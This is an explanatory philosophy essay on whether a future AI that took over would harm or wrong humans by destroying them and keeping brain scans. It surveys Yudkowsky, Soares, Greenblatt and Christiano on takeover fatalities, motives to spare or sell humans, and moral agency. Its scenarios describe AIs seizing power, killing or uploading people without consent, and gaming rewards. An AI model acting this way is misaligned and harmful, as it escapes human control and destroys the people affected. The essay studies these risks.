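# Moral relations between future AI and humans, and whether archiving humans as data would harm them

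## What would it mean for an AI to archive humans?

In discussions of advanced AI, archiving humans means gathering information about people and keeping it, usually after they have died. The information could be as limited as a family's home videos or detailed enough to rebuild a working mind. The idea comes up mainly among writers who worry about an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize effectively all power against the intentions of the people who built them. Many of those writers expect the systems to kill everyone. Some also think the systems might keep copies of the dead, but it is not obvious how much better that would be than extinction without copies, or whether it would be better at all.

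Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, briefly describe the scenario in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are answering readers who hope that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at practically every mental task, would spare humanity out of interest in its history. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would have any such interest, but argue that even if it did, it would not need to keep humans alive and well to remember them. It might instead preserve human brains "in amber", or store a digital file of how people's atoms used to be arranged.

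Yudkowsky and Soares add two stranger versions. In one, the AI occasionally runs emulations of humans (computer programs that reproduce the working of a scanned brain) in a controlled setting. In the other, the AI's probes meet a distant alien civilization with its own superintelligence, and the aliens buy a copy of the record of Earth and run digital humans for their own purposes. They call this the most plausible story they know in which humanity goes on living after such an AI, and add that the digitized humans could then debate whether it was technically true that "everyone died". They do not regard it as a happy ending. They mostly expect a superintelligence just to kill people, though estimates differ. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* offers a guess that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive, in expectation.

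The joke about the zoo raises a serious question, but Yudkowsky and Soares describe the scenario too loosely to answer it. A brain in amber is a physical object, a file describing a person's atoms is data, and an emulation is a running process that may or may not have experiences. Someone could reasonably object to each for a different reason.

### Five cases

Moving a mind from a brain to a computer is commonly called "uploading". In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) sorts its possible forms by whether the process destroys the original brain or leaves it intact, and by whether the copy starts running instantly or after a delay. He also considers uploads that a later AI reconstructs from whatever records a person left behind.

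Many people expect the destructive form to come first. In one version, technicians freeze a brain and analyse it layer by layer, recording where the neurons and other relevant parts lie and how they connect. They then load this information into a computer model that also simulates how neurons behave. Slicing the brain makes the scan possible but destroys the brain. A nondestructive scan would need imaging from outside the skull, fine enough to capture what individual neurons and synapses do, and Chalmers saw no such technology on the horizon when he wrote.

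Put together with the Yudkowsky and Soares scenario, these distinctions give five cases.

| Case | What happens to the body | What the AI stores | Does anyone have experiences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | The archiving does not touch it; the person may live on or die of something else | Writings, videos, medical data, a genome: too coarse to rebuild the mind | The person, while alive; nobody in the archive |
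| Brain scan that leaves the person alive | It survives | A scan that might be detailed enough to rebuild the mind | The person, while alive; nobody in the archive |
| Destructive scan, never run | The scan destroys the brain and the person's body dies | The same kind of scan | Nobody, once the scan is complete |
| Destructive scan, revived long afterwards | The scan destroys the brain and the person's body dies | The scan, for years or perhaps for billions of years, and then a running emulation | Nobody during storage; afterwards the emulation, if emulations can be conscious |
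| Destructive scan, run at once | The scan destroys the brain and the person's body dies | A running emulation, and perhaps the scan as a backup | The emulation, if emulations can be conscious, with little or no gap |

The line between a record and a brain scan is less firm than the table suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares use "record" for everything an AI might keep, including the file of atoms. In the table, a record is data too coarse to rebuild a mind from, but what counts as too coarse depends on who does the rebuilding. Chalmers thinks it "not out of the question" that a superintelligence could go a long way toward reconstructing a person from video, writings and the testimony of friends, since the known structure of human brains limits what the missing parts could be. If he is right, an AI that kept only such records might be able, centuries later, to reconstruct much of the minds of the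 people they describe.

Brains in amber are also hard to place in the table. They belong near the destructive scans, since the brain has stopped and nobody is having experiences. But the tissue is still there, so a later technology might restart the brain itself instead of copying it, which would be impossible after a scan that slices the brain.

An unrun scan (a stored scan that never becomes a running emulation) is identical to a scan that somebody later revives, up until the revival. In both cases, the procedure destroys the brain and the file goes into storage. An AI that promised revival might fail to deliver it, and an AI that never planned to revive anyone might sell the file to someone who did. So at the time of scanning, both the AI and the person may be unable to know whether the scan will ever be run.

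Philosophers also disagree about whether an emulation would experience anything. According to biological theories of consciousness, no program could, however exactly it copied a brain. According to functionalist theories, consciousness depends on causal organisation, so a good enough emulation would almost certainly be conscious. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. If the biological theories are right, then in all three destructive cases the person dies and no conscious being takes their place, whatever the computer does. If an emulation is conscious, philosophers still disagree about whether it is the same person as the one who was scanned.

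### Moral status, harm and wronging

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a similar definition and uses "moral standing" as a synonym. A driver who brakes to avoid hurting a dog treats the dog as having moral status, but he doesn't treat a parked bicycle that way if he brakes only for its owner's sake or to avoid damaging his car.

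What moral status demands depends on the moral theory. Utilitarians judge acts by the total well-being they produce, so for them a being has moral status if its interests count toward that total. Others think that such a being gives everyone reasons that come before the total and may conflict with it. Someone who ignores those reasons without justification wrongs that being in particular, which is more than choosing a worse outcome. People usually think all ordinary adult humans have full moral status, which protects them equally and very strongly. For example, it forbids killing one such person to save several others.

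A moral patient is a being that others can wrong because it has moral status. A moral agent is a being that can have duties and be responsible for keeping or breaking them. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent. A babysitter is a moral agent and can be responsible for forgetting to feed the baby.

A being has an interest in something if that thing can make its life go better or worse. A being's interests may differ from its wishes. For example, a boy who dreads the dentist still has an interest in healthy teeth.

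In *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), the philosopher David DeGrazia proposes that a being has moral status when moral agents have obligations regarding it, it has interests, and the obligations rest at least partly on those interests. A stored scan that nobody runs does not seem to have interests, though the person who was scanned did. If an AI has duties about what it does with the scan, they would have to rest on the interests of the person who used to exist, or on those of an emulation that might exist one day.

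To harm someone is to make them worse off or to set back their interests. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh describes a case in which Ann throws a stone at Bob and breaks his nose, and separates two questions: what puts Bob in a harmed state, and what makes it true that Ann brought that state about. Ann's throw explains both, but in an AI takeover the two answers might differ. If an AI scans people whom a plague is about to kill anyway, one could think they suffer a terrible harm and still hesitate to say that the scan inflicted it.

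Harming someone is also different from wronging them. Rabenberg, in *Harm*, does not object to the requirement that a theory of harm should not presuppose that harming is wrong. For example, a baker who ruins a competitor by opening a better shop across the road has harmed him, but on most views has not wronged him.

An act can also wrong someone without harming them. *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis* (Healey, 2017) discusses a case from the philosopher Arthur Ripstein, who imagines letting himself into a stranger's house and napping in his bed while the stranger is at work. Ripstein uses burglar's keys that do not damage the lock, wears lint-free pyjamas and a hairnet, and leaves everything clean. The stranger is no worse off, yet nearly everyone would say that Ripstein has wronged him.

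The nap is a puzzle for anyone who thinks that wrongs are connected to interests, because it is hard to find an interest that it sets back. David Owens, whose theory Healey criticises, proposes that people have an interest in its being a wrong to them when others use their property without consent. Healey objects that this is empty, because one could explain any supposed wrong by positing an interest in its being wrong, without showing how the act makes a life go worse. He suggests a less direct connection. People have interests in privacy and in control over their homes, so they could reasonably reject a rule that let strangers use their beds at will. They are therefore entitled to expect strangers to keep out. The napper violates that expectation and thereby wrongs the owner, even if the owner loses nothing on this occasion.

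Healey's account seems the better of the two, and it applies to archiving with little change. If an AI scanned a sleeping woman's brain from outside the skull, stored the scan and never opened it, she would wake up, notice nothing and live exactly as she would have otherwise. It would be hard to say what harm the AI had done her. But people have at least as much interest in controlling access to their minds as to their beds, and they could reject a rule that let anyone copy the contents of their minds. If so, the AI would have wronged her. So proving that archiving is harmless would not be enough to show that it is permissible.

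### Two readings of "moral standing toward humans"

People who ask whether a superintelligence would have moral standing toward humans may be asking whether it would have duties to humans, which concerns the AI as a moral agent. Or they may be asking whether it would have claims of its own strong enough to override human claims, which concerns the AI as a moral patient.

Whether an AI has duties to humans is a separate question from whether humans have duties to it. A newborn has moral claims on others but no duties, and an AI might be the reverse. On another page of the supplement, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence would not necessarily be conscious in the ways that matter. According to *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, sentience is among the properties philosophers most commonly cite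 as the source of moral status. An AI that could reason about its duties but felt nothing might therefore owe humans a great deal, while they owed it nothing for its own sake.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reasons that come from moral status are impartial. They do not depend on a promise or a family tie, and they apply to every moral agent, including an intelligent Martian if there is one. They would also apply to an AI, whether or not humans had built it, provided that it was a moral agent, which is a large assumption.

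*Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* describes a runaway trolley that will kill a human unless someone diverts it onto a track where five sheep are stuck. Most people think it permissible to divert the trolley, if not obligatory, because they give the human a higher moral status and so let the human's claims override those of the sheep. A being whose moral status was above ours, as ours is supposed to be above that of sheep, might reason about humans in the same way.

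Suppose an AI needs the Earth's matter for a purpose that benefits it enormously, and its claims outweigh those of everyone alive. It takes people's brains apart and stores the scans. The AI may have acted permissibly, but whether it harmed anyone is a separate question. If someone rightly diverts a trolley onto a side track where it kills sheep, the sheep are still harmed, and a full justification for killing them has to take that harm into account. It is less clear what harm the scans involve. If a destructive scan is simply a death, the AI has to weigh billions of deaths against its own gain, but it may have much less to justify if the people in some sense survive in storage. Some philosophers would deny that even an ordinary death harms the person who dies.

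The order of the questions matters because nobody can judge whether the AI's claims override human ones without first knowing what the humans lost. Asking whether the AI has reason to regret the act would not show what they lost. On the encyclopedia's account, even a justified override of full moral status leaves reason for strong regret, but the presumption against interfering with a being of that status holds whether or not the interference harms it. An AI could therefore have good reason to regret scanning the sleeping woman even though she lost nothing.

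## Why would an AI archive humans instead of leaving them alone or destroying them?

An AI that had seized all power and did not care about humans would probably kill them. Soares gives the basic argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*. Whatever the AI wants, it can usually get more of it with more matter and energy. The biosphere contains a lot of energy, and enclosing the sun to collect its light would freeze the Earth even if the AI never touched it. People who have built one superintelligence could also build a rival, and killing them is probably easier than guarding against that forever.

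Soares points out that the number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and that the remaining horses are around because some people like them. He is answering people who argue that humans haven't killed all the cows. By the same reasoning, an AI would need a reason to keep humans in any form. To archive them, it would need a more specific reason, one strong enough to stop it from discarding people but weak enough to be satisfied by something less than living people.

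### Concern for humans and respect for boundaries

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks an AI would need to care about humans only very slightly to spare them. In a comment under Soares's post, he estimates that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only about a billionth to a trillionth, mostly by letting it expand about a month sooner than if it kept the Earth habitable. A trillionth of humanity's present resources is about $100 a year, and people collectively spend far more than that on wildlife, or on honouring gods they doubt exist. Christiano suspects that most minds have messy preferences, and he sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would care less than this about the civilization that built it. He still puts the chance that a takeover kills billions at about 50%, partly because AIs at war with each other might not have time to avoid killing people.

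Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit about humans, and keep caring as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as fully aligning it with human intentions. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expects such an AI to build an improved version of them. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature and end up redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffer. If an AI filled a small habitat with creatures that fit its idea of humanity better than people do, Soares would say that it had killed everyone.

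Another commenter on the same post suggests a motive that doesn't depend on caring about humans in particular. An AI trained on human culture might come to respect the boundaries of any moral patient it met. It would not want to create humans if there were none, but it would leave alone any who already existed, and it would treat a species of octopus people the same way. The commenter doesn't expect a superintelligence to reason its way out of this respect, because the first AIs to have it would also design their successors and would not give them goals that conflicted with it.

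Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also finds this kind of motive fairly natural. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he points out that even people with rather utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Christiano has made a similar argument, and Soares replied that a weaker creature would welcome only a few of the many ways to respect its preferences. For example, humans who met a young alien civilization might try to teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it asked for. Christiano answers that if the aliens hated the help, most people would try something else. That seems right, but it's much less clear how often training would give an AI the same habit.

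An AI with this motive would have a reason not to archive anyone. Cutting up a person's brain to copy it crosses one of the most serious boundaries there is, so the AI would presumably do it only if it had no other way to save the person, or if the person asked.

### Curiosity, history and research

Curiosity may not give an AI a good reason to archive humans either. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would be curious. Chess programs win without a human player's determination, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI could likewise investigate the world without feeling fascinated by it. Even if it were curious, minds it designed itself would satisfy almost any taste in minds better than humans would. They think that an AI that found humans more fascinating than anything else would probably treat them horribly.

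An interest in history would better explain why an AI would archive humans. The AI could study the files without running any of the scans, much as a historian of ancient Rome works mostly from documents.

Tom Dekan, in *AI Needs Us?*, assumes that a superintelligence would want to learn as much as possible, and argues that it would therefore have to keep humans alive. He thinks no model of humanity could replace the original, so an AI that destroyed humanity would lose information it could never recompute. He draws first on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. For something random or intricate enough, that program is about as long as a full description of the object, and Dekan thinks a human life may be like this. He adds Stephen Wolfram's idea that the only way to find out what some processes will do is to run them step by step. He also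 appeals to chaos theory, using the example of a billiard ball. Predicting its ninth collision requires accounting for the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and predicting its 56th requires accounting for every particle in the universe.

One reader objects that, by the same reasoning, an AI bent on maximal learning should turn humans into computers that calculate pi, since the only way to learn more digits is to compute them. Dekan answers that such an AI would prefer more complex subjects. Another reader raises an objection that is harder to answer. This reader argues that things made to be interesting will usually be more interesting than things that merely happen to exist, and that humanity, like rocks and stars, merely happens to exist. To answer this, Dekan would need the AI to be interested in humans specifically, which does not follow from a general love of learning.

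Dekan's argument also does little to rule out archiving. If humans are too complex for shortcuts, the AI has to run the whole process step by step, but it could do that with a faithful emulation on a computer. Chaos would soon make the emulation's life differ from the one the original person would have led, but a researcher would still have a human life to study. Dekan objects that such a detailed simulation would be conscious, so switching it off would be killing. This would deter only an AI with moral scruples, but he set out to argue from the AI's curiosity.

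Research on humans might also have a practical use. A third reader suggests that an AI might simulate many civilizations to predict the other AIs it could meet in space, and would need some real humans to calibrate the simulations. After that, it would no longer need the humans. Dekan doubts that calibration could succeed. If it did succeed, an AI might reasonably keep some scans in case it needed to recheck its results.

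### Selling scans to aliens

An AI that didn't care about humans, and had already learned everything it wanted from them, might still keep them to sell. In reply to a commenter, Greenblatt guessed that 60% of his hope that an AI would have a small motive to spare people came from trade, and 40% from the AI's own concern for them.

The same commenter points out that an AI would have to decide what to do with humans before it knew whether aliens existed or what they would pay for. Keeping scans would let it wait, because it could later sell them to aliens who wanted to give humans a good life, put them in a zoo, or keep an untouched copy in storage. It could even rebuild the solar system for a buyer who wanted that. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something that typical humans regarded as nearly as bad as death.

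Soares agrees that an AI might plausibly save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. But he says that people who ask why an AI would kill us are usually wondering why it wouldn't leave us alone, trade with us or care about us, not whether it might sell us to aliens. He has also pointed out that humans would have no part in the bargain, because they would already be dead and the AI would have everything they might have offered. What happened to them next would depend on how competent and compassionate the aliens were. A reader commenting on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* sees only about a 5% to 10% chance that aliens would give an AI a reason to keep humans around. The reader argues that the aliens would have to be kind in a very specific way, so that the absence of humans saddened them even if a trillion other happy beings existed. Greenblatt suggests in his post that a tiny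 fraction of possible buyers might be enough, if those few spent a reasonable share of their resources.

Some versions of the trade are acausal, meaning that each side acts on a prediction of what the other would do, without any contact between them. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) describes one such scheme. Suppose that humans build an aligned superintelligence and settle much of the universe. They could simulate many worlds in which a young AI has just taken over, and give ten real planets to any AI that spared its humans. A young AI in our world could not be sure that it was not in such a simulation. By sparing people, it would give up one planet if it was in the real world and might gain ten if it was in a simulation. Matolcsi reports Soares's objections, which include that futures in which humans succeed may be too rare to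 offer much in return, and that the survivors might prefer to use their planets for something else.

If the scheme worked, it would discourage archiving. Matolcsi would give the AI ten planets for leaving people alive and free. He would give it only two if it killed everyone and ran their uploads in a virtual world, and only if he were assured that the uploads had experiences like those of physical people.

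### Greenblatt's estimates

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt tries to quantify these possibilities. He assumes that a takeover happens and considers three ways it might kill people. The AI's industry might make the Earth uninhabitable, the AI might kill people to win or keep power, or it might kill them because it wants them dead.

Greenblatt first considers whether an AI's industrial expansion would kill people. Sheltering people while the AI boils the oceans or takes the planet apart would probably delay it by less than a month. Preserving the Earth would take more, though probably still under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads might use something like a trillionth. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, whether from concern or from trade.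 He then allows a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, because the AI is impatient, is racing other AIs, or never gets around to such a minor goal. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). He raises the odds of survival a little because the AI might care much more than this, or might not want to expand quickly. His final estimate is a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, which includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

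An active wish to kill humans adds an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction. If industry has not already caused extinction, he guesses that the takeover itself kills about a quarter of people in expectation, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone. Combining these estimates, he gets about a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points and brings the expected share of people killed to about half. This is an average over outcomes that range from almost nobody dying to everyone dying.

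The inputs to this arithmetic are guesses, and Greenblatt calls the post "pretty low-effort notes". He doubts that moving from 25% dead to 90% dead should change much about what people do now. In the comments on Soares's post, he first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later cut it to about 20%. Under his own post, he then raised the chance that industrial expansion kills most people, or does something similarly bad to them, to perhaps 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25%. In one comment he thinks it more likely than not that an AI would be kind enough to want humans alive, but in another he puts the chance at about 35%.

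The totals also depend on what Greenblatt counts as death. He counts an upload as survival if the person consents or would be fine with it on reflection, and as death if they would still reject it, even if they object to how the AI treats them afterwards. Suppose an AI scans two sisters without asking and runs both as emulations. If one would come to accept her new life and the other never would, Greenblatt counts one death. In the comments, he adds that an upload the AI pauses and never restarts is also a death, though he expects an AI with any motive at all to run its uploads, since running them would take so few resources.

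A commenter worries that an AI could get people to accept uploading by manoeuvring them into choosing between death, a bare shelter and an upload with a thousand times the standard of living. Most people might choose the upload on reflection, but the commenter thinks their consent would be ambiguous at best. Greenblatt agrees that such cases are messy, but says that counting every upload without informed consent as a death would make little difference to his figures. That is a claim about how often such uploads would happen, and it leaves open whether acceptance on reflection could make them permissible.

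### Does slight concern buy a slight share?

Greenblatt's 85% figure depends heavily on what it means to care slightly. An early comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objects that he too readily assumes an AI that cares slightly about humans would devote a small share of its resources to them. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 would buy only peaches rather than spend 1% of her budget on apples, unless she also wanted variety. Similarly, an AI that cared a little about humans might always prefer some other use of the resources needed to save the Earth. Even if saving the Earth meant giving up only one galaxy in a billion, the AI might prefer to keep the galaxy.

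Greenblatt replies that the shopper has a slight preference for apples, whereas by slight caring he means that the AI would give up a small share of its resources, even after learning how much it has. He accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter in the universe would not do this. But people often don't think that way, and he sees no strong reason to assume that every advanced AI would.

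His distinction answers the objection that he made a simple mistake, but it doesn't show how likely the generous kind of caring is. Two AIs might give the same answer when asked whether they would like humans to survive, even if only one of them would give up any resources for it. Another commenter thinks a superintelligence is unlikely to set aside fixed shares of its resources, because applying that habit generally would badly weaken its other abilities. Others point out that an AI might have a huge number of equally minor concerns, or might judge each planet separately and never rank humans first. Greenblatt's argument requires the generous kind of caring to be fairly common, and so far he supports that only with an analogy to people.

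Whether an AI would archive people also depends on how much of its resources it would devote to them. On his figures, an AI willing to devote a billionth of its resources to people could preserve the Earth, while one willing to devote only a trillionth might have enough only for uploads. So an AI that archived people because it cared about them would have to care by an amount within a fairly narrow range.

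### Is keeping brain scans different from everyone dying?

Soares and Yudkowsky often say simply that everyone will die, and some critics think this is misleading. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, one critic argues that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If an AI might well spare people, telling them that they will almost certainly die frightens them with something false. The critic compares this to a climate activist claiming that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone.

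Soares replies that all the futures he can foresee involve something he would plainly call death. He admits that aliens might restore people from stored scans, but doesn't think he needs to mention this every time. Most people say they believe in an afterlife, but still warn their friends about lethal dangers without adding that death may not be the end. He has granted elsewhere that never mentioning stored scans could mislead people, though he doubted that mentioning them would comfort anyone.

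The comparison with an afterlife works well for a scan that sits in storage. If a doctor told a man that an operation would kill him but the hospital would keep a detailed file on his brain, he would probably still think he was going to die. Some people would think being archived was worse than death. A commenter on Greenblatt's post expects that many religious people, who hope their souls will live on, would prefer an ordinary death to being uploaded and traded to aliens.

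Greenblatt thinks people might survive with their bodies rather than only as scans, and perhaps eventually have a star of their own. His main reason is that keeping them physically alive would require little more of the AI than scanning them. To scan everyone, the AI would first have to round them up before its industry killed them, and that delay is most of what it would give up. Once it had rounded them up, it could put them in shelters instead. If the AI were patient, giving humans a whole star later would be a tiny sacrifice compared with the delay. If he is right, "everyone dies" leaves out a possibility that most people would care about a great deal.

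The commenter who worried that people could be manoeuvred into consenting finds this hard to believe, since storing people without running them sounds like it would take far fewer resources than supporting them and their descendants indefinitely. Greenblatt's answer about the delay seems good enough if the AI wants the people themselves to survive. It works less well if the AI wants a historical record or something to sell, because a scan might be all it needed. Sheltering people would then use resources, however few, without benefiting the AI.

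## Would a far more capable AI owe humans anything?

Whether a far more capable AI would owe humans anything depends on whether it is a moral agent and on where moral duties come from. If duties come only from bargains between roughly equal parties, people who have lost all their power may have no claims left. How the AI treats people is a separate question. It could keep them alive out of curiosity, or store their scans to sell, without owing them anything, and it could also owe them a great deal but fulfill none of those duties.

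### What moral agency requires

A moral agent has to be able to understand moral reasons and act on them. A bear that mauls a hiker harms him but doesn't wrong him, because a bear can't consider whether the hiker has a claim not to be mauled.

It is less clear whether a moral agent also has to be conscious. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that a person is anyone with two "moral powers". The first is a sense of justice, which is the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and act from them, and the second is the capacity to form and pursue an idea of a good life. They argue that neither power requires sentience (the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad), and that behaviour alone can be sufficient evidence of both. Rawls's persons have rights as well as duties, so his idea covers more than moral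 agency, but a being with a sense of justice could presumably have duties.

An AI that had never felt anything might not fully understand why it is bad to hurt someone, but that wouldn't obviously free it from having duties. It would have only other people's descriptions of suffering. Even a woman born unable to feel pain has been sad and frightened, which can help her understand why she mustn't burn people. The AI could still know that a man has refused to be scanned, and treat his refusal as a reason to stop.

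Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that no current AI has the two moral powers. They don't expect the powers to appear by themselves as AI improves, so developers would most likely have to build them in deliberately. The powers would also have to last. A copy of a language model that runs for a few minutes could be sentient during that time, but it is much less clear that it could be a person. If this is right, an AI might become capable enough to seize power without becoming a moral agent.

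If such an AI took people's brains apart, it would harm them without doing wrong, as a flood does. The blame might fall on its builders, just as a man who lets a dangerous dog into a playground is responsible for the bites even though the dog isn't. The builders would be more like someone who left the gate open by accident, because an AI takeover is by definition something they didn't intend. How much blame they deserved would depend on what they could have foreseen and what precautions they took. If thousands of people had each contributed a little, it might be hard to find anyone who deserved much blame.

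### Hume's weaker creatures

Hume, in *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, argues that justice, by which he mainly means rules about property, exists only because it is useful. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would bother with ownership. If a ship sank, the survivors could seize whatever would keep them afloat, whoever owned it. People usually live between these extremes, where everyone gains from having such rules.

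Hume then imagines creatures who live among humans and can reason, but are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us regret mistreating them. He thinks the "laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently, but we would not owe them justice. They would have no rights against us and would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed. Rules of justice would be useless because the stronger side would never suffer without them.

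After an AI takeover, humans might be in the position of these creatures. Hume's view would still count against some kinds of archiving, since dismantling someone's brain against her will is not gentle. But an AI that scanned a sleeping woman from outside her skull would have treated her gently enough, and on Hume's view she would have no right that the scan could violate. Healey's account of wronging implies the opposite, because whether she is wronged depends on which rules she could reasonably reject, not on whether she could fight back.

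Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, points out that on Hume's view the powerless can suffer inhumanity but never injustice. She doubts that humanity protects them well enough. Hume thinks almost everyone is moved by the suffering of others, including strangers and animals, but that people act on this feeling mostly for those close to them, and even then not reliably. On Zagorac's reading, he gives no reason to call someone vicious for failing to help people outside their own circle.

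An AI might give humans even less protection. Humanity in Hume's sense is part of human nature, and it needs sympathy with other people's feelings to trigger it. An AI might have neither. Hume allows for some duties that hold when the feeling is missing, such as a father's duty to look after children he doesn't naturally care for. But the father lives among people who would disapprove if he neglected them. An AI that had seized all power might have nobody whose disapproval mattered to it.

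Hume thinks that humans stand in this position toward animals. He adds that Europeans were tempted to imagine the same about the peoples they colonised, and treated them without justice or humanity. The word "imagine" suggests that he thought the Europeans were mistaken. An AI that could defeat everyone on Earth would not be making that mistake, so Hume could not criticise it on the same grounds.

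### Bargaining with nothing to offer

The philosopher David Gauthier also ties morality to mutual advantage. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argues that it is rational for self-interested people to accept limits on how they treat each other, because each does better when everyone accepts them. He accepts that a morality of this kind does not cover someone who has nothing to offer the others.

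Humans might keep some bargaining power if several AIs competed for their work, since people could leave the AI that treated them worst. This would last only while human work was worth having. Humans might also benefit from agreements between others. Chakrabarti (2025) updates an open letter that asks future AIs to spare humanity, and tries to give reasons that don't depend on caring about people. For example, aliens might judge an AI by how it treated humans. An AI that spared its creators might also help establish a norm that its own creations would follow.

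Even if these reasons are good, they would not give the AI duties to humans. If two neighbours agree not to break a vase, each owes it to the other to be careful, but neither owes anything to the vase.

Bargaining views also exclude many people alive today, such as abandoned babies, who have nothing to offer in a bargain. Rawls covers children by counting anyone with the potential to develop the moral powers, but as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note, he puts off a full discussion of people who lack that potential, such as some people with severe intellectual disabilities. Most of us are more confident that mistreating such a person would be wrong than that any theory of bargaining is correct. This is a good reason to think that bargains are not the only source of duties, in which case humans would not lose all their claims by losing their power.

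### Duties that don't depend on power

Kantians think moral duties bind every rational agent because it is rational, regardless of what it is made of or how powerful it is. *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights* (2019), which covers what machines and humans would owe each other, describes Kant's basic principle as a test of whether an action could work if everyone did it. Lying fails the test because there would be no communication if everyone lied.

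This test may not protect humans, though. If everyone scanned the minds of those weaker than themselves, scanning would still work. A person might reject this rule because someone stronger could come along, but an AI that was sure it would always be the strongest could accept it.

Kant's requirement to treat rational beings as ends in themselves, and never merely as means, offers more protection. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) applies it to AI systems that make decisions about people. On the Kantian view it describes, a just AI must treat humans as people who can ask for an explanation, refuse, and demand a correction, not solely as objects to predict, manipulate or classify. An AI that scanned someone without asking would fail this standard, even if it preserved the data carefully.

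Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, thinks Kant's requirement covers every sentient animal, not only the rational ones. If she is right, humans would have a claim on a superintelligence even if it replied that they barely count as rational by its standards. To see that they have this claim, it would only need to recognise that they can suffer.

Utilitarian views also give humans a claim that doesn't depend on power. They require a moral agent to count everyone's well-being, so an AI considering whether to kill a farmer for the matter in his body has to count what he would lose, even if he can't defend himself. But it also has to count the good it could do with the matter. If that good outweighs the farmer's loss, a simple utilitarian view would require the AI to kill him, while a Kantian view would normally forbid it. By the same reasoning,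 the simple utilitarian view could require an AI to destroy humanity even if it took full account of human interests.

### Having a duty, recognising it and acting on it

An AI might have duties to humans that it never recognises, or it might recognise them without acting on them. Similarly, a man who promises to water his neighbour's plants still has a duty to do so if he forgets the promise, or if he remembers it and doesn't bother.

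The philosopher Nick Bostrom claims that an AI with almost any level of intelligence could act on almost any final goal, meaning one it pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and by intelligence he means skill at achieving goals, whatever they are. In his best-known example, a superintelligence wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns all matter, including people, into paperclips.

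Many people find this hard to believe because they expect a superintelligence to be good at ethics too. The philosophers Müller and Cannon consider an AI whose goal is to win at the board game Go. If it is clever enough to realise that killing all humans would improve its chances, they ask, why would it not also realise that killing all humans is bad?

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that the AI could consider whether killing humans is bad, but the answer would depend on what "bad" meant. If it meant winning fewer games of Go, killing humans would not be bad. If it meant reducing the total amount of pleasure in the world, the AI might agree that killing humans was bad and do it anyway, because it didn't care about pleasure.

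Häggström also thinks that such an AI would rarely change its goal after reflecting on it, because it would judge any alternative by its current goal. An AI that wants paperclips would nearly always expect to get fewer of them if it cared about ecosystems instead, so it would keep its goal. He imagines one exception, in which a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return for the change, the stronger AI offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The paperclip maker rewrites its goal because doing so will leave more paperclips in existence.

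In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Leonard Dung concedes that moral reasoning might go along with intelligence. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at writing ethics papers or working out what it ought to do, but Dung argues that it might still not care. In a summary of the article, he mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis, the physicist Werner Heisenberg being perhaps the most striking exception. This is some evidence of a link between intelligence and morality in humans. But humans usually start with some concern for other people, and learning more could make that concern better informed without creating it.

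People often reconsider what they want out of life, but Dung suggests two reasons why a superintelligence might not. Our real final goals may be more like the drives to eat and breathe, which we don't revise. AI may also differ from us because of how developers train it. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to maximize a reward that its developers have defined. Developers can train very capable programs to pursue almost any reward, including a pointless one. Some programs have learned to collect points in a video game by moving in circles forever.

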